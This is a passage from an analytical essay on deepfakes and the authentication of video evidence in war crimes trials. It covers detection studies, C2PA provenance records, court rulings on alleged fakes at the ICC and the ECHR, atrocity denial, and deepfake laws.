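In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured some of these rates for still images. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a new picture from the description, which made 1,200 fakes. The researchers showed each of 136 people without forensic training ten real and ten fake images. They also gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

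| Who judged the images | Real images judged correctly | All fakes caught | Fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 people | 64.2% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Four AI models, on average | 100% | 44.1% | 5.9% |

People did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Thinking for longer did not help, as the fastest fifth of answers were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the slowest fifth. People also called just over half of the real receipts fake, often because of creases and crooked edges that real receipts have.

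The AI models made the opposite mistake. They never called a real image fake, so their verdicts of "fake" were always right, but the average model called 94.1% of the best generator's fakes real. By the method of the previous section, if the alternative is a fake from that generator, a verdict of "real" from an average model multiplies the odds that the image is real by 1/0.941, or about 1.06. This is even weaker evidence than the invented figure of 1.125 would give.

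Asking several models is not much better. All four models missed 39 percent of the fakes, compared with about 10 percent if their errors had been independent. People and models made less similar errors, and each group corrected some of the other's, but both were wrong on 15 percent of the images.

One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real and described the natural light and texture. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt toast with good tomatoes. This supports Hamilton and Okeowo's case for involving local people, since someone who knows how soldiers in a particular town dress or talk may notice a mistake that a technician in another country would miss.

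Tan and colleagues also tried three specialised detectors, which did far worse. The best caught 9 percent of the fakes, and one caught none. All three date from 2020 to 2023, before any of the generators in the study existed. The results show how poorly detectors work on newer fakes when nobody updates them, but they are little evidence of how well the best detectors of 2026 work.

The results may not apply to war crimes footage. The images were stills of objects, the participants knew that some were fake, and they had no witnesses or case files to consult. Trained investigators would probably do better, but conflict footage is often blurry and compressed, which makes detection harder.

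Detection tools also raise false alarms. Wojciak and anlen describe how one tool flagged a video from a legal case against protesters in Georgia as AI. Somebody had blurred parts of the video and drawn a red circle around the important area, which human experts recognised as ordinary editing. They also report that it is far harder to show that a video is genuine than that it is fake. One clear sign of manipulation can be enough to expose a fake, but finding none may only mean that the forger was good.

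### Signed records of where a file came from

An alternative is to have the camera document a video's origin at the time of filming. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record to each file, with statements about how and when it was made or edited. The record includes a hash of the content, and the device or program signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, and recompute the hash to see whether the content has changed.

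A valid record therefore proves that whoever held the key signed these statements about this file and that nobody has altered either since, but not that the statements are true. As Dashti explains, the signer or the device may be untrustworthy, and the event may not have happened as shown. For example, someone could use a C2PA camera to film a fake video playing on a monitor, much as somebody filmed the Tajirish footage, and the result would have a valid record.

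The April 2026 version of the standard has labels for media generated wholly or partly by AI. Such a label would expose a careless forger. But phones also use AI to improve ordinary pictures, so investigators need to know what the AI did before drawing any conclusion from a record of AI use.

An investigator can usually infer very little from a missing record, because most atrocity footage comes from people with ordinary phones, and platforms often strip out the record along with other metadata. Dashti treats a missing record as neutral for such footage, unless the file should have had one or there are signs that someone removed it. Investigators also cannot count on AI companies to mark fakes. Some generators add a watermark, a hidden signal in the pixels, but Tan and colleagues point out that anyone can run a generator that adds no watermark on their own computer, or remove a watermark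 by having a second model slightly repaint the image.

Even if every new phone signed its videos, courts would still have to handle older, unsigned footage for decades, because war crimes cases take so long. The videos of Al-Werfalli's killings could not have had a C2PA record, because C2PA did not exist until 2021.

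## How courts and lawmakers have dealt with alleged fakes, 2020 to 2026

### The end of the Al-Werfalli case

No defence lawyer had the chance to challenge the videos of killings by Mahmoud Al-Werfalli. On 24 March 2021, reports spread online that unknown attackers had killed him in Benghazi that day. In its *Prosecution notification of the Death of Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2022), the ICC Office of the Prosecutor asked the judges to withdraw both arrest warrants.

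Libya had not officially confirmed the death, so the prosecutors again relied partly on social media. They cited Facebook condolences from the spokesman for Haftar's forces, a video of an unidentified man who said he was in charge of the burial, and a video in which Al-Werfalli's mother said she would seek justice. The judges closed the case in June 2022. According to the news report *ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case*, they had also considered witness statements and photographs. A wanted man has a reason to fake his death, and his friends could have staged such posts without AI. Redactions in the public filing hide most of the other evidence.

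### How judges have answered claims of fakery

The European Court of Human Rights also had to rule on a disputed image, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The photograph showed a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, and came from his own social media profile. Investigators had used it to place his unit at Pavlovka, a site of Russian artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Only one of the photograph's two versions showed a number on the tank behind him. According to Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI*, Russia challenged the photograph by citing this difference and a slight halo around Tarasov, and suggested that the whole column of tanks might be copies of a single vehicle.

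The judges accepted the explanation that Tarasov had replaced his profile picture with a version without the number. They held that indications of "potential" fakery in the rest of the photograph fell "quite significantly short" of establishing fabrication. The European Court of Human Rights delivered the decision on 25 January 2023, the date Strasbourg Observers (2025) gives, although Just Security dates it to November 2022. In its later judgment on the merits, the court found that Russia had itself disclosed fabricated information about the downing of flight MH17.

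The 2022 decision is only a loose guide for the International Criminal Court (ICC), because Russia was defending itself against other states and nobody's liberty was at stake. A criminal defendant does not have to prove that anything is fabricated.

The ICC faced a similar dispute in the case of Al Hassan, whom it convicted in June 2024 of some of the charges over crimes in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012 and 2013 (ICC, *Questions and answers*, 2024). The defence disputed the authenticity of several prosecution videos, which nobody had formally authenticated, but the judges relied on them anyway. They gave four reasons in a footnote (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, *New evidence, new challenges*, 2026). A witness recognised some of the locations, a geolocation expert identified the same likely places, another expert used metadata to work out when the files were last modified, and other videos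 that had been authenticated showed similar scenes.

This was reasonable for footage from 2012, before deepfakes existed, but it would be a poor model for footage from 2026. Three of the four reasons concern the setting, which face swaps and inpainting leave unchanged, and the fourth relies on metadata, which people can fake.

In July 2025 the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic. The record contained about 943 items related to Facebook evidence. *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (Irving and Rewald, 2025) reports that the judges dismissed "mere submissions" of tampering as speculative and refused to presume that Facebook material is unreliable just because people post falsehoods there. But the judges also held that the material could not by itself prove who had written a post, and that an IP address could not prove where someone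 was. Tampering was unlikely because Facebook had supplied the data through the Irish authorities, a safeguard that is missing when an investigator copies a video from an anonymous account.

### A mock hearing and a guide for judges

In 2022 the Global Legal Action Network, the investigative group Bellingcat and a Swansea University project staged a mock hearing under the law of England and Wales. The prosecution wanted to use a video of an airstrike in Yemen that an investigator had found on Twitter. The defence objected that the source was unknown, the metadata was missing, and somebody had spliced two videos together. It also argued that an open source analyst was not a real expert.

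The judge accepted the analyst as an expert and was prepared to let a jury see the video, with directions about its weaknesses. *Old Doubts, New Doubts*, by McDermott, Queener and Simon, lists what persuaded the judge: the expert's report, other online material, a statement from a doctor who had treated the wounded, and the upload time, which was too soon after the attack for sophisticated alteration. A Dutch appeal court gave a similar reason for trusting videos in a real war crimes case. They appeared on YouTube on or shortly after the day of the events, and investigators found no earlier versions.

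The argument from upload time is weaker now than it was in 2022. A forger then would have needed time to alter a video convincingly, but a text-to-video model can now produce a scene in minutes. The doctor's statement is still just as useful, at least as evidence that the attack happened.

Practitioners and academics, including those who wrote the Just Security article, have since produced a guide for judges on evaluating online imagery, available in five languages. It uses examples to explain geolocation and similar techniques, and tells judges to consider the source, the camera's viewpoint and any corroboration. The Just Security article also suggests that judges list the information that should come with any video, such as its metadata, where someone found it and who has handled it. Such a list would help most with unchallenged videos, since judges may otherwise never learn where they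 came from.

### What ICC judges expect

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges (11 sitting and one recently retired) for *New evidence, new challenges* between October 2022 and March 2025. Nine had heard the term "deepfake". Two of the other three first learned about deepfakes from the paperwork for the interview.

The judges did not expect an unsupported claim that a video was fake to succeed. One said the standard is about reasonable doubt, "not about all doubt", and that nobody could get a video disregarded just by calling it a deepfake. Several said they would exclude a video if it was a deepfake, though no specific court rule requires this. They trusted lawyers not to submit evidence they knew was fake, and to challenge the other side's evidence if they suspected manipulation. Only one of the 12 judges wanted new admissibility rules.

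Judges disagreed about who must prove a video's authenticity, and when. One said that the party relying on a video must prove it is real and should support it with testimony in court. Another thought that demanding technical proof for every video would waste time, especially if the other side did not contest it. The difference matters most for a defence team that suspects a fake but cannot afford an expert. Under the first approach, the prosecution would have to produce evidence of authenticity even if the defence raised no challenge, while under the second, the defence would at least have to contest the video.

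The interviews are probably a better guide to the judges' instincts than to how they would handle a good fake. They ended before Google released Veo 3 or OpenAI released Sora 2. The interviewers also reassured at least one judge that it would be "rather difficult" to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video that appears in international trials. That was fair at the time, but it may have made the judge less worried. Another judge said that the phone videos from Timbuktu "can't be deepfakes", but that judges would have to be more demanding with footage from Ukraine because the people involved there are more sophisticated.

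### Why few defendants have called footage fake

Defendants have rarely tested this confidence. Anne Hausknecht, one of the interviewers, studied domestic prosecutions of international crimes and found that defendants dispute the relevance of footage, or what it reliably shows about their guilt, much more often than its authenticity. Just Security reports much the same from a wider review of case law. One exception was the trial of Guy Reffitt over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. His lawyer suggested that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake, but the jury convicted him.

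The source of the footage may be part of the explanation. Several recent trials used photographs and videos that police had seized from phones and USB drives. It is hard for a defendant to claim that a video on his own phone is a deepfake, though he can argue that it does not show him committing a crime. The defence can more easily dispute the authenticity of anonymous videos from social media.

Case law also misses some possible damage. If a prosecutor drops a genuine video because authenticating it would cost too much, no judgment records the loss. Vazquez Llorente (2024), in *Deepfakes in the Dock*, predicted that doubts about authentic evidence would lead to acquittals of guilty people. This prediction has not really been tested at the ICC. Dashti notes that no chamber there has yet decided a fully developed objection that evidence was AI-generated.

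### Denial outside court

Outside court, people now routinely call real evidence fake. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), opens with the US strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some Iranian opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic.

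Chesney and Citron expected wrongdoers to benefit from the liar's dividend by denying evidence against themselves. After the Minab strike, the denials came from opponents of the Iranian government, which had a long record of lying about its own violence. The people who posted the denials had not carried out the strike and may well have believed what they wrote. Victims can therefore lose the benefit of real evidence even when the people responsible for an attack say nothing.

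Fakes can also help people dismiss real evidence. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The picture then circulated as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated, and it kept circulating after an investigator found the original. Two years later, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the government's massacre of protesters that January. Fact-checkers exposed the image as fake, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the episode helped the Iranian government cast doubt on all records of the massacre.

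Some of the real records from that January would be hard to defend. Contacts in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement. The photographs showed only the ground because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. An investigator cannot easily geolocate a patch of pavement. If an official called the photographs fake, rebutting the claim might require a witness, who might be in danger.

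Alimardani and Rigot collected examples but did not measure how many people believed the denials. None of their examples shows a court rejecting genuine evidence. The more immediate danger to prosecutions is that witnesses will stop recording because they expect nobody to believe them, or that governments facing a sceptical public will feel less pressure to cooperate with investigators.

### Whether the rules of evidence should change

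Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who studies technology, argued in *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020) that courts should not panic, because they have always had to deal with forgeries and already have authentication requirements, expert witnesses, cross-examination and penalties for lawyers who misbehave. Pfefferkorn also warned of a "reverse CSI effect", in which people come to expect overwhelming technical proof before giving any evidence weight. *Old Doubts, New Doubts* points out that this would favour the police and governments over victims of abuses, who often can't afford such proof.

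In an ordinary American jury trial, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find a video authentic, and the jury decides whether it is. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, argued in *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023) that the judge should decide whether a video is authentic instead, because jurors may be unable to forget a vivid fake or may start to distrust everything.

The ICC has no jury, so moving the decision from jury to judge would change nothing there. Its judges could still screen evidence more actively by ruling on it earlier. In recent trials they have usually accepted whatever the parties submit and assessed it at the end, so a defence team may not know until the judgment whether the judges took its objection seriously. The record so far supports Pfefferkorn's view, since judges have dismissed weak claims of fakery under the existing rules. But courts have had little practice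 applying those rules to good fakes, and they would not know if they had missed one.

Dashti proposes a procedure in three stages that would work within the ICC's existing rules:

1. The party offering a video explains where it came from, how it was collected and preserved, and why it is reliable. A video that could decide the case needs much more support than a background clip.
2. A party that wants the judges to look more closely gives a concrete reason, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata, a second version or a visible anomaly. "Videos can be faked" is not enough.
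3. The judges choose a response in proportion to the doubt and to the importance of the video. They might order disclosure, hear an expert, require corroboration or give the video less weight. They would exclude it only in exceptional cases.

Russia's objection to the Tarasov photograph would probably have passed the second stage, because Russia pointed to a second version and a halo. It would then have failed at the third, once the judges heard why there were two versions. The second stage would therefore stop only the least supported objections, which seems about right for a test that decides only whether to look into an objection.

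The difficulty is article 67(1)(i) of the Rome Statute, which protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". Dashti argues that the second stage respects this because the accused has to give a reason but does not have to prove anything. Even if the reason is too vague, the judges still have to weigh the video rather than treat it as genuine, and the prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dashti compares the stage to Rule 79, under which the defence must give notice if it plans to rely on an alibi.

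The comparison with an alibi is weaker than it looks, because a defendant knows where he was but may know nothing about how a stranger's video was made. The better the fake, the fewer concrete flaws he can point to, so Dashti's second stage would be hardest to pass when the fake is most convincing. Dashti partly addresses this by lowering the threshold when the prosecution holds the original file or the collection records, and by suggesting that judges consider disclosure before rejecting an objection as too vague.

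Dashti also accepts that making the accused produce an expert before the judges will listen would come close to violating article 67. The proposal therefore respects that protection on paper, but in practice it would do so only if judges kept scrutinizing decisive videos after an objection failed. Busy judges might be tempted to treat the failed objection as settling the matter.

American rule-makers have considered a stricter test. A draft federal rule would require the objector to present enough evidence to support a finding that AI had fabricated the item. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee responsible decided to hold the draft in reserve. The test would be hard to reconcile with article 67, because an accused person would need evidence of fabrication before getting an inquiry.

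Suppose a case like Al-Werfalli's reached trial, and the commander said someone had put his face on a rival's body. At the first stage, the prosecution would present the upload history, the geolocation and any corroboration. At the second stage, the commander could not just say that such videos can be faked, but a military record placing him in another town that day should be enough. The judges could then order the prosecution to hand over its collection records and ask an expert to examine the face. If neither step settled the matter, they should give the video little weight as proof of who fired, even if it was good evidence that the prisoners died.

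### Deepfake laws since 2019

As a legal remedy, Koenig proposed punishing people who make and spread malicious deepfakes, and in 2019 she criticized national laws as piecemeal and narrow. There are many more laws now, but most still deal with harms other than the ones she wrote about.

The main American federal law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act might cover a fabricated video of soldiers sexually abusing an identifiable prisoner, but not a fabricated execution. Britain has also made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. Koenig called this kind of law too narrow because deepfakes can do many other kinds of harm.

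The European Union's AI Act is broader because its definition of a deepfake includes realistic false images of events as well as people, so it covers a fabricated massacre. Since 2 August 2026, article 50 has required anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with exceptions such as lighter duties for art and satire. Someone trying to frame a commander would not label the video, and the duty has legal limits too. It does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The act applies to users outside the EU only if the output is used inside it.

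The act also requires providers of AI generators to mark the output in a way that software can detect. These marks are more likely to help an investigator, at least when the forger is careless.

Article 70 of the Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, is the law that comes closest to addressing Koenig's concern. It makes it an offence for a party to present evidence to the ICC that it knows is false or forged, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. This would cover a lawyer who knowingly submitted a deepfake, but not a militia member who posted one online for an honest investigator to find, because the militia member is not a party to the case. A prosecutor could try using the article's ban on interfering with the collection of evidence, but would first have to find out who posted the video.
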